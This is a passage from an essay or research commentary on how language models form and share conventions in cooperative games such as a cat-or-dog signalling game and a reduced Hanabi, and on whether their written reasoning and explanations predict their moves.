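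A model with a fixed idea of the natural convention should do well with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy. Before being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier, which lets Bob see the animal, about 75% of the time. Afterwards it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the lamp on, whichever animal it saw. Its moves suggest that it expected its copy to share a convention, but it had no consistent convention of its own.

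Hayler and colleagues also compared three open models' explanations with the longer reasoning the models wrote before answering. The two matched closely, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning is faithful to how the models decide. But a match between two texts doesn't show that either one determined the move. Turning the reasoning off made OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B play markedly worse. This is better evidence because it shows that writing out the reasoning affects their choices, though it doesn't establish that the stated convention is the part that matters.

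In a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, most failures happened because the players made different assumptions about hints. Often the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played eventually, but the player who gave it did not. The explanations were useful here because they showed which convention only one player was relying on.

In another set of tests, Hayler and colleagues avoided the problem of unreliable explanations by having models write a complete program for both players before the game. The program's rules determine its moves, so anyone can read the convention in the code and predict how the program will play. In the cat-or-dog game, these programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both seats, but −0.51 when programs from different models played together. Some programs put both pairs of words in alphabetical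 order and used that order to match cat with "off" or "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1.

For models that choose each move as they go, a similar test in full Hanabi would use the conventions stated in a model's explanations from one set of games to predict its moves in another. Someone who hasn't seen those moves should make the predictions, and a second person should try without the stated conventions, using only literal information and the model's overall patterns of play. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the explanations help predict the model's moves. Ramesh and colleagues have released records of 1,520 games with the models' prompts and responses, which would be a good place to start.
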